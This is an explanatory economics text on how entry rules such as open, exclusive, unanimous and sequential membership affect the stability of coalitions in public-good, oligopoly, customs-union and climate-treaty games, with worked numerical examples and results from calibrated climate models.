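In *Stable Coalitions*, Carraro and Marchiori compare open and exclusive membership when payoffs rise steadily and when they rise and then fall. They also vary other assumptions, such as whether players move simultaneously or in turn. The size of the stable coalition depends heavily on the combination of assumptions, ranging from a few signatories to full cooperation, so they offer no general ranking of the two entry rules by coalition size.

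### Whether members would carry out a refusal

A right to refuse applicants has little effect if members would rather not use it. They may announce that the club is closed, but then admit a useful applicant who asks to join. If everyone expects this, the announcement deters nobody, and a coalition structure that depends on it isn't stable.

The definitions of Eyckmans and Finus answer much of this objection, because they count a refusal only if enough members would lose by admitting the applicant. Those members refuse in their own interest, so they don't have to carry out a threat that would hurt them. In the three-country example, admitting C would halve the payoffs of A and B. In the research club with the first formula, admitting a fifth member would lower the payoff of each of the other four by 1.

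The objection applies more strongly to the Delta game, because a list can exclude a player who would be welcome, as happens when all four players stand alone. Strong Nash equilibrium removes this problem.

The refusal that makes (3,1) stable has another weakness. The lone outsider refuses a trio member to protect its payoff of 9.5, but it receives that payoff only while the trio lasts. The refused member can still leave and stand alone without losing anything, since it receives 5.5 either way. The outsider's payoff then drops to 5.5. Both singletons would now gain by forming a pair, where each receives 6, so the outsider has no reason to refuse again. The players end up in (2,2), where nobody gains by moving alone.

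The usual tests of stability miss this route because they consider only one move. Finus describes farsighted stability, in which a player considers the whole chain of reactions before it moves. A farsighted member of the trio would leave, so (3,1) is stable only if the players are short-sighted or if leaving involves some small loss. Country C cannot put similar pressure on A and B because it belongs to no agreement that it could leave. It can join only by offering them enough to make its entry worthwhile.

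## Unanimous formation: no agreement unless everyone named agrees

Under unanimous formation, a coalition exists only if everyone named in it agrees, so one refusal or exit dissolves it. A member that leaves the grand coalition of four therefore can't keep benefiting from the joint work of the other three. The right to refuse applicants doesn't remove that benefit, so it cannot hold the four together.

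Unanimous formation differs from unanimous accession, the vote on newcomers that Finus and colleagues call unanimity voting. Under that rule, any one of four members can keep a fifth state out, but it can't end the pact by leaving, because the other three carry on.

### The Gamma game

Hart and Kurz also defined the Gamma game, which uses this stricter rule. Players announce lists as in their Delta game, but a coalition forms only if everyone on a list has announced exactly that list. All other players remain alone.

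Finus and Rundshagen illustrate the rule with six countries:

| Country | List it announces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | Forms a pair with 2 |
| 2 | {1,2} | Forms a pair with 1 |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | Alone, because 1 and 2 left it off their lists |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | Alone, because 6 announced a different list |
| 5 | {4,5,6} | Alone, because 6 announced a different list |
| 6 | {6} | Alone by choice |

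In the Delta game, countries 4 and 5 would form a pair because their lists are identical. In the Gamma game, country 6 prevents that pair by staying out, although it can't join 4 and 5 against their will and they can't force it to join them. Finus and Rundshagen think that requiring this much consensus fits real negotiations over international pollution.

### Full cooperation becomes stable

The next table uses the four players from the earlier example. It compares what a member receives by staying in its coalition with what it receives by leaving to stand alone, first if the other members stay together (as in the Delta game) and then if their coalition dissolves (as in the Gamma game).

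| Starting structure | Member stays | Member leaves, others stay together | Member leaves, coalition dissolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (2,2) | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| (3,1) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| (4) | 8 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

A lone defector's payoff now falls from 8 to 3.5, instead of rising to 9.5 as before, because its three former partners go back to supplying 1 unit each. Players who leave together and form their own coalition also lose, getting 4 each as a pair or 5.5 each as a trio. The grand coalition is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium. Finus and Rundshagen prove this for any number of identical countries, including when each further unit of effort is worth less than the last.

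The more players there are, the more each loses by leaving. When all n players cooperate, each receives n²/2. A player whose exit dissolves the agreement receives n − ½, a loss of (n − 1)²/2. With a hundred players, its payoff would fall from 5,000 to 99.5. The three-member limit that holds under open and exclusive membership therefore does not apply under unanimity.

Unanimous formation makes the grand coalition safe, but (3,1) is also a strong Nash equilibrium. The three members would all prefer the grand coalition, or even two pairs, but they need the outsider's consent for both. The outsider already has 9.5 and would drop to 8 in the grand coalition or 6 in two pairs. A member of the trio also can't put pressure on the outsider by leaving. Under exclusive membership, leaving did not lower the member's payoff and could push the players towards two pairs. Here it dissolves the trio and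 lowers the member's payoff by 2, so the free-rider is safer than under exclusive membership.

If players can move only one at a time, every structure is stable under this rule, including the one in which all four stand alone, because no single player can create a coalition and none gains by destroying one. If groups can move together, (1,1,1,1), (2,1,1) and (2,2) are no longer stable, because in each of them all four players would gain by agreeing to form the grand coalition.

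Finus and Rundshagen found a simple description of what remains. If benefits rise in proportion to total effort, the strong Nash equilibria of the Gamma game are exactly the Pareto-optimal structures, meaning those that no other structure can improve on for one player without hurting another. With twelve players, there are five:

| Structure | Total effort |
|---|---|
| (12) | 144 |
| (11,1) | 122 |
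| (10,2) | 104 |
| (9,3) | 90 |
| (8,3,1) | 74 |

The unanimity rule is equally compatible with full cooperation and with an outcome in which the players make about half as much effort. Which of the five outcomes they reach depends on factors outside the rule, such as the order in which they speak or a mediator's proposal.

### Why stability rises with the consensus required

Finus and Rundshagen's 2003 comparison of six membership rules includes four exclusive rules besides the two open ones. These four are very likely the games in another of their 2003 papers. *A Non-cooperative Foundation of Core-Stability in Positive Externality NTU-Coalition Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2003) compares Hart and Kurz's Delta and Gamma games with two of Finus and Rundshagen's own, called H and I.

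The comparison found that coalitions are more stable when forming them requires more consensus. This result depends mainly on a positive externality, a condition that Finus and Rundshagen made explicit in their 2009 version.

For the Delta and Gamma games, the reasoning takes four steps:

1. Start from any structure and let a player or a group leave. In both games, the movers can form new coalitions only among themselves, because everybody else is still announcing the old lists.
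2. In the Delta game, the players left behind stay together. In the Gamma game, they become singletons.
3. With a positive externality, the movers do at least as well if the players left behind stay together. Every move that pays in the Gamma game therefore pays in the Delta game as well.
4. A structure from which no move pays in the Delta game must then be stable in the Gamma game too.

None of these steps requires the players to be identical. The third step fails if outsiders lose from other players' cooperation, since a player that leaves would then want its old partners to split up. In the four-player example, only (3,1) is stable against group moves in the Delta game, while both (3,1) and the grand coalition are stable in the Gamma game.

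The H-game appears to be harsher still. Finus and Rundshagen showed that its strong Nash structures are the alpha-core stable ones, meaning that no group can guarantee all its members a gain however the other players respond. With a positive externality, the worst response is for everyone else to stand alone. A group considering a move must therefore allow for the collapse of every other agreement, even one it never belonged to. This extra threat does not change the result for the four players, because only (3,1) and (4) survive a joint move by all of them.

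Finus and Rundshagen understandably call it counterintuitive for policy that requiring everyone's consent can help cooperation. Their stability test checks whether anyone would leave an existing structure, not how hard that structure was to create. Unanimity can make an agreement difficult to reach while also giving members much to lose by leaving it once it exists.

### When players decide in turn

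Governments rarely announce their decisions at the same moment. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, keeps the requirement of unanimous consent but lets players act in a fixed order:

1. The first player proposes a coalition that includes itself.
2. The other players named in the proposal accept or refuse, one after another.
3. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members take no further part. If one refuses, that player makes the next proposal.
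4. The remaining players continue in the same way until everyone belongs to a coalition or stands alone.

A coalition that has formed can neither admit new members nor lose old ones. A player can therefore commit to staying out for good by forming a "coalition" of one. Bloch assumes that players don't mind delay but receive nothing if they never settle.

With identical players, the game often reduces to one in which players take turns naming coalition sizes. The first player names a number k, and a coalition of that size forms. The next remaining player then names a size, and so on. Bloch shows that this simpler game gives the same coalition sizes as the full game if players in earlier coalitions do better than those in later ones. This condition holds in the present example because small coalitions form first.

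Let E(m) be the total effort that m remaining players will supply once they have sorted themselves into coalitions. If the first of these m players names k, its coalition supplies k² units, and its own cost is k²/2. Leaving aside the effort of coalitions that have already formed, which it can't change, its payoff is

k²/2 + E(m − k).

One player alone supplies 1 unit, so E(1) = 1. With two players, the first gets 2 by naming 2 and 1.5 by naming 1, so they form a pair and E(2) = 4. With three players, naming 3 gives the first player 4.5, naming 2 gives 3, and naming 1 gives ½ + 4 = 4.5. Finus and Rundshagen follow Ray and Vohra in breaking ties towards the larger coalition, so the three form a trio and E(3) = 9.

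With four players, the first can expect 9.5 from naming 1, 6 from naming 2, 5.5 from naming 3 and 8 from naming 4, so it names 1 and stays out. The other three cooperate. Repeating the calculation gives the following results, with coalitions listed in the order they form.

| Players | Coalitions | First player's payoff | Its payoff if all cooperate | Total effort | Effort if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
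| 2 | (2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (3) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | (1,3) | 9.5 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | (5) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | (1,5) | 25.5 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| 7 | (2,5) | 27 | 24.5 | 29 | 49 |
| 8 | (8) | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

The first player wants to commit to staying out, but this benefits it only if many of the others then cooperate. If the first of five players stays out, the next will too, so only three cooperate and the first player gets 10.5. It does better by proposing that all five cooperate, which gives it 12.5. If the first of six players stays out, the other five all cooperate and it gets 25.5. With seven players, the first has to pair up with one other to leave the same group of five, and it gets 27.

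Finus and Rundshagen next find full cooperation at 13, 20 and 31 players. With 100 players, the calculation gives coalitions of 1, 5, 20 and 74, which together supply 5,902 units of effort, compared with the 298 possible under exclusive membership and the 10,000 from full cooperation.

The result for four players depends on how the tie among three is broken. Suppose an indifferent player chooses the smaller coalition instead. If the first player stays out, the second now does too, and only a pair forms. The first player then gets 5.5 instead of 9.5. It would get 8 in the grand coalition, so it proposes that all four cooperate, and total effort rises from 10 to 16. Under this tie rule, all players cooperate when there are two, four or seven of them, but not when there are three, five or six.

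Finus and Rundshagen also tried a cost of effort that rises exponentially, and found full cooperation with two, four, seven and eleven players. The particular numbers therefore mean little, but in all these versions full cooperation appears, disappears and reappears as the number of players grows.

The same commitment to stay out appears in Bloch's model of price cartels, in which firms choose how much to produce. Early firms stay out until just enough remain for a cartel to be worth forming. By his formula, the first three of twenty identical firms stay out and the other seventeen form the cartel. Each of the three earns seventeen times as much as a cartel member. The seventeen still form the cartel because each earns slightly more than it would if all twenty competed.

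Players with different interests may not settle in a predictable way. In one of Bloch's examples, player a most wants a partnership with b, b with c, and c with a. He shows that this game has no equilibrium in which players respond only to the coalitions already formed and the current offer. Equilibria exist if players also consider how often someone has made an offer before, but these are hard to regard as forecasts.

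### Simultaneous decisions and a coordinator

Finus and Rundshagen conclude that deciding in turn can lead to less cooperation than deciding simultaneously. The grand coalition is always an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but in the sequential game it is one only for some numbers of players. The same difference arises in their five-country example, where each further unit of effort is worth less than the last. The countries' combined payoff is 236.1 if all stand alone and 240.4 if all cooperate. When the countries decide in turn, one stays out and the total is 239.2. When they decide simultaneously, both this outcome and full cooperation are stable.

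They therefore suggest that a short negotiation period is good for environmental treaties. The model only loosely supports this advice, because a government facing a deadline can still declare on the first day that it will not take part. If others believe it, the decisions are sequential however short the conference is.

An international organisation might help the countries reach the better outcome. Finus and Rundshagen model one that can recommend an outcome but not enforce one. The countries follow its recommendation only if each expects to do at least as well as without it.

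Take the four players again, deciding simultaneously. There are five strong Nash equilibria if the players have names: the grand coalition, and four versions of (3,1) that differ in who stays out. If each is equally likely, a player can expect

(8 + 9.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5)/5 = 6.8.

The organisation recommends the grand coalition, each player gets 8, and nobody objects. When the players decide in turn, the organisation can only recommend the order in which they decide. Every order leaves three players inside the coalition and one outside, and the four players' payoffs total 26, so one player can gain from a different order only if another loses. If all orders are equally likely, each player's expected payoff is 6.5.

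The organisation's most useful recommendation would therefore be that everyone decide at once. Finus and Rundshagen expect it to succeed, because each player expects a payoff of 8 from deciding at once and 6.5 from deciding in turn. This works only while no player knows its place in the order, since a country that already knows it can commit first expects 9.5 and has good reason to refuse.

### Would the others really dissolve the agreement?

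The grand coalition is stable in the Gamma game because a player that leaves expects the other three to end up alone with 3.5 each. They would get 5.5 each as a trio, but they can't form one in the game because their lists still name the fourth player, whose own list no longer matches theirs. But three governments in this position could meet the next day and sign a pact of three. If the fourth government expects them to do so, it leaves, because it expects to get 9.5 outside the pact.

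The objection is stronger for larger agreements, because the remaining members lose more by letting the agreement lapse, which makes it harder to believe that they would. If one of a hundred players leaves, the other ninety-nine get 99.5 each if they dissolve their agreement and 4,901.5 each if they keep it.

Bloch makes a related criticism of this family of stability tests, saying that they rely on "ad hoc assumptions" about how others behave after a group has moved. The Gamma and Delta games both assume a reaction rather than deriving it from what the remaining players would want.

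The size-naming calculation derives how the remaining players respond when one leaves, and in some cases that response supports the threat of a break-up. When one of five cooperating players leaves, it would get 16.5 if the other four stayed together and 4.5 if they all split up. If each of the four looks ahead, one of them also stays out and three cooperate, so the player that left gets 10.5, less than the 12.5 it had before. No player therefore gains by leaving the agreement of five alone. This doesn't depend on anyone choosing to punish the player that leaves, because the second player stays out in its own interest. Under the same tie rule, an agreement of four isn't protected in this way, because the remaining three stay together when one leaves.

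Delay can also make up for some of the missing credibility. Suppose that the three need time to negotiate a new pact, and that for a share t of the total period they have no agreement. The player that left then averages

3.5t + 9.5(1 − t) = 9.5 − 6t.

The player loses by leaving only if the delay, t, lasts more than a quarter of the period. With a hundred players, ninety-nine of whom eventually form a new agreement, the delay would have to last almost half the period.

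### The gamma-core and the case for waiting

How the other players respond to an exit also matters when a grand coalition bargains over dividing its gains. A division is in the gamma-core if no group would do better by leaving, assuming that every player outside the group would then act alone. In the example, a single player who leaves can get 3.5, a pair 8 in total, and a trio 16.5 in total. Dividing the grand coalition's 32 equally gives them 8, 16 and 24, so the equal division is in the gamma-core. If the others were instead expected to stay together after a single exit, at least one player would gain by leaving, whatever the division.

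Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, defends the optimistic view by treating coalition formation as an infinitely repeated game. In his analysis, the grand coalition forms if the gamma-core is not empty, meaning at least one division passes the test.

If the game is repeated, the remaining players may have a reason to break up. In the four-player example, the three get 5.5 each if they settle for a trio. If they refuse to cooperate until the fourth comes back, they get 3.5 each while they wait and 8 each afterwards. They do better by waiting if the wait takes up less than five ninths of the period. But the fourth player can wait as well. It also gets 3.5 in the meantime, and if the three give in first it gets 9.5. The outcome therefore depends on which side expects the other to give in.

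Renegotiation can sometimes help cooperation. *Multilateral Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* finds that players who can write binding contracts and later renegotiate them reach an efficient outcome whenever the grand coalition is efficient, despite externalities. Starting from (3,1), the trio could offer the outsider 11 to join the grand coalition and keep 7 each. Each of the four would gain 1.5. This works only if the outsider can't take the payment and leave again, and that kind of binding commitment is the hardest for states to give one another.

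### Minimum participation clauses

A treaty can include part of the threat in its terms. A minimum participation clause delays entry into force until a stated number or list of states has ratified. If the pact of four takes effect only after all four ratify, a state that holds out gets 3.5 instead of 9.5. The other three don't have to take any action against it. They just have no obligations until all four have ratified.

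The clause also removes the ambiguity of the Gamma game, where players could settle on a list of three. If this treaty is the only one available, either all four cooperate or nobody does. All four staying out is still a Nash equilibrium, but if they jointly decide to ratify, each player's payoff rises from 3.5 to 8.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, treat the threshold as something countries decide. In the four-player example, a threshold of three would produce a trio and one outsider, with an average payoff of 6.5, while a threshold of four would give everyone 8. Players who don't yet know who would stay outside will agree on four, but a player already sure of being the outsider will argue for three.

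This clause partly answers the renegotiation objection. The three willing states can still abandon the stalled treaty and write another with a threshold of three, which would raise each state's payoff from 3.5 to 5.5. But they would have to negotiate and ratify a new text, and the clause deters a holdout to the extent that this takes long enough.

A clause about entry into force also handles refusals to join better than it handles exits. Once all four states have ratified and the treaty is in force, the clause has no further effect, so a state that withdraws leaves the other three under the treaty and collects 9.5. To reproduce unanimous formation in full, the treaty would also need a term that ends it when membership falls below the threshold, and the remaining members would have to resist the temptation to suspend that term.

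Finally, the threat of no agreement works only on states that prefer the agreement to none. In the previous section's example of three unequal countries, a pact of A, B and C without transfers gives A and B 2.5 each, against 4.5 with no agreement. If the treaty requires all three, A and B refuse and nothing comes into force, although a pact between the two of them would have given each 5 and also raised C's payoff. Every state on a required list can block a treaty in this way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until every state on its list has ratified it.

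## When outsiders are harmed, open entry can produce the larger coalition

Members of an environmental treaty seldom want to turn a state away, because each newcomer does some of the work. Firms that share technology, or countries that drop tariffs for one another, may well want to turn applicants away. Their cooperation hurts outsiders, which gives those outsiders good reason to apply, but the members may do better without them.

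In *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997), Yi argued that the sign of the externality organises results that otherwise look unrelated. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi give the usual summary in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (2012): typically only small coalitions are stable if outsiders gain when a coalition grows, while most models predict the grand coalition if outsiders lose. The grand coalition prediction assumes that outsiders who want to join can do so. Yi therefore compared three rules: open membership, Bloch's sequential version of unanimous formation, and a rule from Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra.

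### Agreements that can only split

In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, Ray and Vohra (1997) assume that all players start in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own coalition, which may split again later, but coalitions never merge. Members of a coalition can bind one another to a plan, but each coalition chooses its plan independently of the others.

A group thinking of walking out looks ahead to where the splitting would end, at a structure that no further walk-out would upset, and leaves only if it would do better there. An equilibrium binding agreement is a plan from which no group gains by starting such a chain of splits. The group doesn't assume that the players it leaves behind will stay together, as in the Delta game, or fall apart, as in the Gamma game.

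If one of the four players supplying a public good leaves the grand coalition, none of the other three gains by leaving too, so they stay together. The player who leaves therefore gets 9.5 instead of 8, and full cooperation fails. Ray and Vohra find that in their public-good economy, full cooperation survives only for certain numbers of players, which are generally sparse. For other numbers, one group produces the good and the remaining players free-ride.

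Ray and Vohra show that three or more players may fail to exploit every gain from cooperation, even when they have full information and can write binding contracts. This contradicts a common view among economists, which goes back to Ronald Coase. Ray and Vohra concede that the ban on mergers limits their result, because a trio and a lone outsider would often like to reopen talks but can't under this rule.

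### What Yi found in the two classes

The table gives the typical outcome under each rule for identical players.

| Rule | Outsiders gain when others cooperate | Outsiders lose when others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Small coalitions, because members of large ones gain by leaving | The grand coalition |
| Unanimous formation, deciding in turn | The grand coalition for some numbers of players, free-riders for others | Often one large coalition that shuts out the rest |
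| Equilibrium binding agreements | The grand coalition for some numbers of players, free-riders for others | Often one large coalition that shuts out the rest |

The results for harmed outsiders rest on three conditions, which Yi also derives for joint ventures from assumptions about costs and demand:

- When coalitions merge, everyone outside the merger loses.
- Members of a coalition gain if it merges with others that are at least as large.
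- A player gains by leaving its coalition for another that is at least as large.

The third condition is the main reason that only the grand coalition is stable under open membership. If two or more coalitions exist, a member of the smallest can gain by moving to another that is at least as large, and nobody can stop it. In the grand coalition, there is no other coalition to join, and a player who left to stand alone would want to rejoin immediately, so nobody leaves.

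When outsiders gain from a coalition, free-riding usually breaks up the grand coalition under open entry. Yi reports that in a cartel whose firms restrict output to raise prices, open membership cannot hold the whole industry together with three or more firms, and Bloch's unanimity game cannot with six or more. Ray and Vohra analyzed a similar cartel of up to nine firms under their own rule. The outcome is inefficient with five to eight firms, and an efficient equilibrium exists with the other numbers.

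Finus and Rundshagen's ranking of membership rules by how much consensus they require therefore belongs to the first class of games. When players are harmed by being left out, requiring consent lets insiders keep them out.

### Four firms that share technology

*Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995) studies firms that form associations to lower their costs and then compete in the same market. The associations could be research ventures or groups that adopt a common technical standard. Members share what they know but do not fix prices or divide the market.

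Suppose there are four firms, and each firm's unit cost falls by 1 for every member of its association, itself included. The market price falls by 1 for each extra unit the firms sell between them. A firm then does best by producing an amount equal to the price minus its unit cost. Solving these conditions for all four firms gives the output of a firm in an association of size k:

A + k − S/5,

where S is the sum of the squared sizes of all the associations. A is larger if demand is strong or costs were low to begin with. The k stands for the firm's own savings, and S/5 for the lower price that results when all the firms' costs fall. Profit is output squared. If A exceeds 1, every firm produces something in every structure.

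The table gives outputs for any such A, and the remaining figures for A = 1.2.

| Structure | Member's output | Singleton's output | Member's profit | Singleton's profit | Total output | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | – | A + 0.2 | – | 1.96 | 5.6 | 7.84 |
| (2,1,1) | A + 0.8 | A − 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| (2,2) | A + 0.4 | – | 2.56 | – | 6.4 | 10.24 |
| (3,1) | A + 1 | A − 1 | 4.84 | 0.04 | 6.8 | 14.56 |
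| (4) | A + 0.8 | – | 4 | – | 8 | 16 |

The externality is negative. When two firms form a pair, the profit of each of the other two falls from 1.96 to 1. When a third firm joins the pair, the remaining firm earns almost nothing. This lone outsider has the lowest payoff of any firm here, whereas it had the highest in the public-good table.

Under open membership, the outsider joins. Its profit rises from 0.04 to 4, and none of the four firms then gains by leaving alone. In every other structure, some firm can profit by moving. In (2,2), for example, a firm that switches to the other pair raises its profit from 2.56 to 4.84. The association of all four is therefore the only stable structure when firms move one at a time.

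The three earlier members would have preferred to keep the fourth out. Its entry lowers each earlier member's unit cost by 1 but its own by 3, because it gets the technology of all three. The newcomer becomes a much stronger competitor, the price falls, and each earlier member's output drops by 0.2. The earlier members would therefore refuse entry if they could veto it or decide by majority vote.

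Refusal lowers total output from 4A + 3.2 to 4A + 2. It also lowers the four firms' joint profit by 2.4A − 1.44, which is positive whenever A exceeds 1. At A = 1.2 (6 in Yi's notation), Yi puts the combined loss to consumers and firms at 21.5 per cent of the greatest surplus they could have between them. Consumers lose 8.88 and the firms lose 1.44.

An association of four is also possible under exclusive membership. Once it has formed, no firm wants to leave on its own, so it is stable against moves by a single firm, as (3,1) is. But three members can leave together, form their own association and raise their profits from 4 to 4.84, and the fourth can't join them without their consent. That makes (3,1) the only strong Nash equilibrium of both the Delta and the Gamma game. In Bloch's sequential game, the first firm proposes an association of three for the same reason.

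No structure here survives open entry under the stricter test of strong Nash equilibrium. Three of the four firms could profit by agreeing on a new address without telling the fourth, because the test holds the fourth firm's announcement fixed. The case for open entry therefore depends on the fourth firm being able to find out where the others went and join them, which would make their move pointless.

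### Buying a way in

Joint profit is higher with all four firms inside, so the excluded firm can afford to pay for admission. At A = 1.2, it gains 3.96 by entering, while the three members together lose 2.52. If it pays each member 1, each member ends up with 5 and the entrant keeps 1, so all four do better than in (3,1).

Under equilibrium binding agreements, the players cannot make this deal after a split, because coalitions can break up but never merge. The four also cannot prevent the split by sharing their profit differently beforehand. They have 16 to divide, so some trio must receive 12 or less in total, and any trio that leaves earns 14.52.

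With more firms, an outsider may not be able to pay members enough to let it in. Take six firms and A = 3, with S/7 in place of S/5. If five form an association and the sixth stays out, each member earns about 18.4 and the outsider 0.1. If all six belong, each earns 14.9. The outsider would gain 14.8 by entering, but the five members would lose 17.4 between them. Consumers would benefit from its entry, but they take no part in the bargaining. Yi concludes that side payments among firms do not remove the incentive to exclude, and that a rule requiring open access can get outsiders admitted when payments can't.

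How many firms a consent rule leaves outside depends on how much the last partner adds. In Bloch's model, the larger association takes in roughly three quarters of the industry, so twelve firms would split into nine and three. Yi changed the way costs fall with size. If each further partner's technology saves much more than the one before, members may want everyone in, and they always do if savings grow exponentially. If each saves less than the one before, an industry of three to seven firms leaves out one, and larger industries divide into three or more associations. Members also admit every firm that wants to join if competition is weak enough, as when the firms' products differ so much that a newcomer takes few customers from them.

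One objection to open access is that firms may invest less if latecomers can join and use the results. Yi leaves investment out of his model and acknowledges the problem. He notes that writers on antitrust law favour an entry fee that repays the early members, but his own results suggest that the members of a large venture would ask for a fee higher than their costs.

The dispute reached the American courts when Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, complained that the Visa network had shut it out. Visa answered that its rules protected its existing investment. Dean Witter won at trial but lost on appeal, where the judges held that Visa lacked the market power to do it substantial harm. In another case, regulators favoured inclusion. Three rival groups were developing high-definition television in the United States until the Federal Communications Commission strongly urged them to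 merge, which they did in 1993.

The simple result for open entry also requires firms to be alike, as Belleflamme showed. Eyckmans and colleagues express the same reservation about games with negative externalities in general. When members differ, how they share the gains matters here too.

### Customs unions

Customs unions are the usual example of a negative externality. In *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition*, Yi (1996) considered identical countries that form such unions to maximise their own welfare. A union raises the combined welfare of its members and lowers that of non-members.

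He compared open membership, which he calls "open regionalism", with unanimous accession, or "unanimous regionalism". Open regionalism leads to a single union of all countries, and so to worldwide free trade. Unanimous regionalism typically does not, because members of a large union fear that another entrant would leave them worse off. Members already sell freely in one another's markets and would have to share that advantage with the newcomer.

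In *Open Regionalism and World Welfare*, Yi (1996) reached the same conclusion in a simpler model with four countries. Customs unions led to global free trade if any country could join, but typically impeded it if members could refuse applicants.

The finding doesn't extend to every kind of trade bloc. In a free-trade area, members drop the tariffs between them but each keeps its own tariff on outsiders. Worldwide free trade may then be unstable under either rule.

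### A penalty for staying out

A public good benefits outsiders, but its suppliers can also impose a penalty that leaves outsiders worse off. William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club commit to a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content of the goods. Any state that adopts the carbon price may join without a vote and escape the tariff. "Club" here refers to the benefit that members keep to themselves.

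Nordhaus tested the design in a model of fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all fifteen regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside.

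In the four-player public good example, a modest penalty on outsiders can be enough to sustain full cooperation. Suppose each member of a coalition imposes a loss of t on each outsider without reducing its own payoff. An outsider facing a trio now gets 9.5 − 3t, while a member of the grand coalition still gets 8. Once t exceeds 0.5, the outsider prefers to join and no member of the grand coalition wants to leave alone, so the grand coalition is stable under open membership. The trio also has no reason to exclude the fourth player, whose entry raises each existing member's payoff from 5.5 to 8.

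In practice, penalizing outsiders with a tariff raises prices for a member's own consumers and may provoke retaliation, so members have to be willing to carry out the penalty. The calculation also assumes that every member applies it. A state that signs the carbon pledge but quietly trades with outsiders on the old terms weakens the incentive for everyone else.

### Classifying a mixed case

Many real agreements both supply a public good and give members an advantage over outsiders. The definition that Eyckmans and colleagues use suggests a practical test, which is whether an outsider ends up better or worse off when another player joins the coalition and everyone adjusts. A gain suggests that the main danger is free-riding, while a loss suggests that it is exclusion.

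The sign of the externality depends on how a coalition's growth affects an outsider that stays outside throughout, not on whether that outsider would gain by joining. In the example with penalties, when a pair becomes a trio, an outsider gains 4 from the extra effort and loses another t in penalties, a net change of 4 − t. With t = 1 it gains 3, so the externality is still positive, yet the outsider would also gain by joining. A penalty can therefore stop free-riding at a level well below the one that would make the externality negative.

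The effect on outsiders may also change sign as the coalition grows, or depend on who is in it. Belleflamme points out that when firms are unequal, outsiders can gain or lose depending on which firms form the association. Even with identical firms, the sign can change as the association grows if some of their technology leaks. Suppose the four firms from the earlier example can form only one association, and a share s of what each member gains from its partners also reaches every outsider. When the first two firms form a pair, each outsider's output changes by 0.6s − 0.4. When a third joins, the last outsider's output changes by s − 0.8. If three quarters of the gain leaks out, outsiders benefit slightly from the first step and lose slightly from the second.

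Even when outsiders lose as an association grows, its members may want to admit them. In the same example, each of the three members loses by admitting the fourth firm only if less than half of the gain leaks. With s at 0.6, outsiders still lose when others join, but the members would welcome the fourth firm, so open and exclusive membership lead to the same association of four. When a case harms outsiders, the next step is therefore to find out what existing members would gain or lose by admitting one.

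With more leakage, the externality becomes positive at every step, but the last firm in this example still joins because membership costs it nothing. If members also had to pay for the research, that firm might prefer to wait for the results, as firms do in Yi and Shin's model of research with high spillovers.

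## What calibrated climate models find under each rule

Economists have put published estimates of the costs and benefits of cutting emissions into the two-stage game to see what entry rules do when states differ as much as real ones. Two of these models compare open and exclusive membership directly. Outsiders gain from cooperation in both, so the results apply to public goods but not to cases like customs unions.

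### Twelve regions over a hundred years

Finus and colleagues used a model called STACO, short for Stability of Coalitions, which divides the world into twelve regions. The United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil each have a region to themselves. The others are groups, such as the energy-exporting countries or the European Union with the fifteen members it had in 1995. The model covers a hundred years from 2010, and each region chooses one average level of emission cuts for the whole period. The payoff of region i is

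γᵢbQ − (αᵢqᵢ³/3 + βᵢqᵢ²/2),

where qᵢ is its own cut and Q is the total. The benefit to the world of one more tonne of carbon avoided is b, which Finus and colleagues set at $77 after a 2005 assessment by the economist Richard Tol. The region's share of that benefit is γᵢ, while αᵢ and βᵢ determine how fast its costs rise. Finus and colleagues took the costs from a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and discounted all amounts at 2 per cent a year. As in the four-player example, each further unit of effort is worth as much as the last.

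The European Union receives 23.6 per cent of the global benefit from emission cuts and China 6.2 per cent, but China can cut emissions far more cheaply. If the two form a coalition, they take into account their combined 29.8 per cent share when deciding how much to cut. It is then efficient for China to keep cutting until its last tonne costs nearly five times as much as it would if China acted alone.

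Twelve regions can form 4,083 different agreements of two or more members if only one agreement can exist. If several can exist, there are 4,213,597 ways to divide the regions. Finus and colleagues tested the stability of each structure under open entry, majority accession and unanimous accession, with one agreement and with several. They ran these tests without transfers and with four ways of sharing the gains.

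Global welfare over the century, measured as the net benefit of the emission cuts, is $6,460 billion without cooperation and $18,838 billion with full cooperation, a possible gain of $12,378 billion. The table gives the best stable structure for the main combinations. The last column shows the share of the possible gain that each structure achieves, calculated as its welfare minus 6,460, divided by 12,378.

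| Entry rule | Agreements allowed | Transfers | Best stable structure | Global welfare, $ billion | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | One or several | None | No agreement | 6,460 | 0% |
| Majority accession | One | None | Former Soviet Union, Brazil and "rest of the world" | 6,974 | 4% |
| Unanimous accession | One | None | China and the energy exporters | 7,204 | 6% |
| Unanimous accession | Several | None | Four agreements with nine members in total | 8,299 | 15% |
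| Open | One | By GDP | European Union and China | 9,476 | 24% |
| Majority or unanimous accession | Several | By GDP | Four agreements with nine members in total | 10,545 | 33% |

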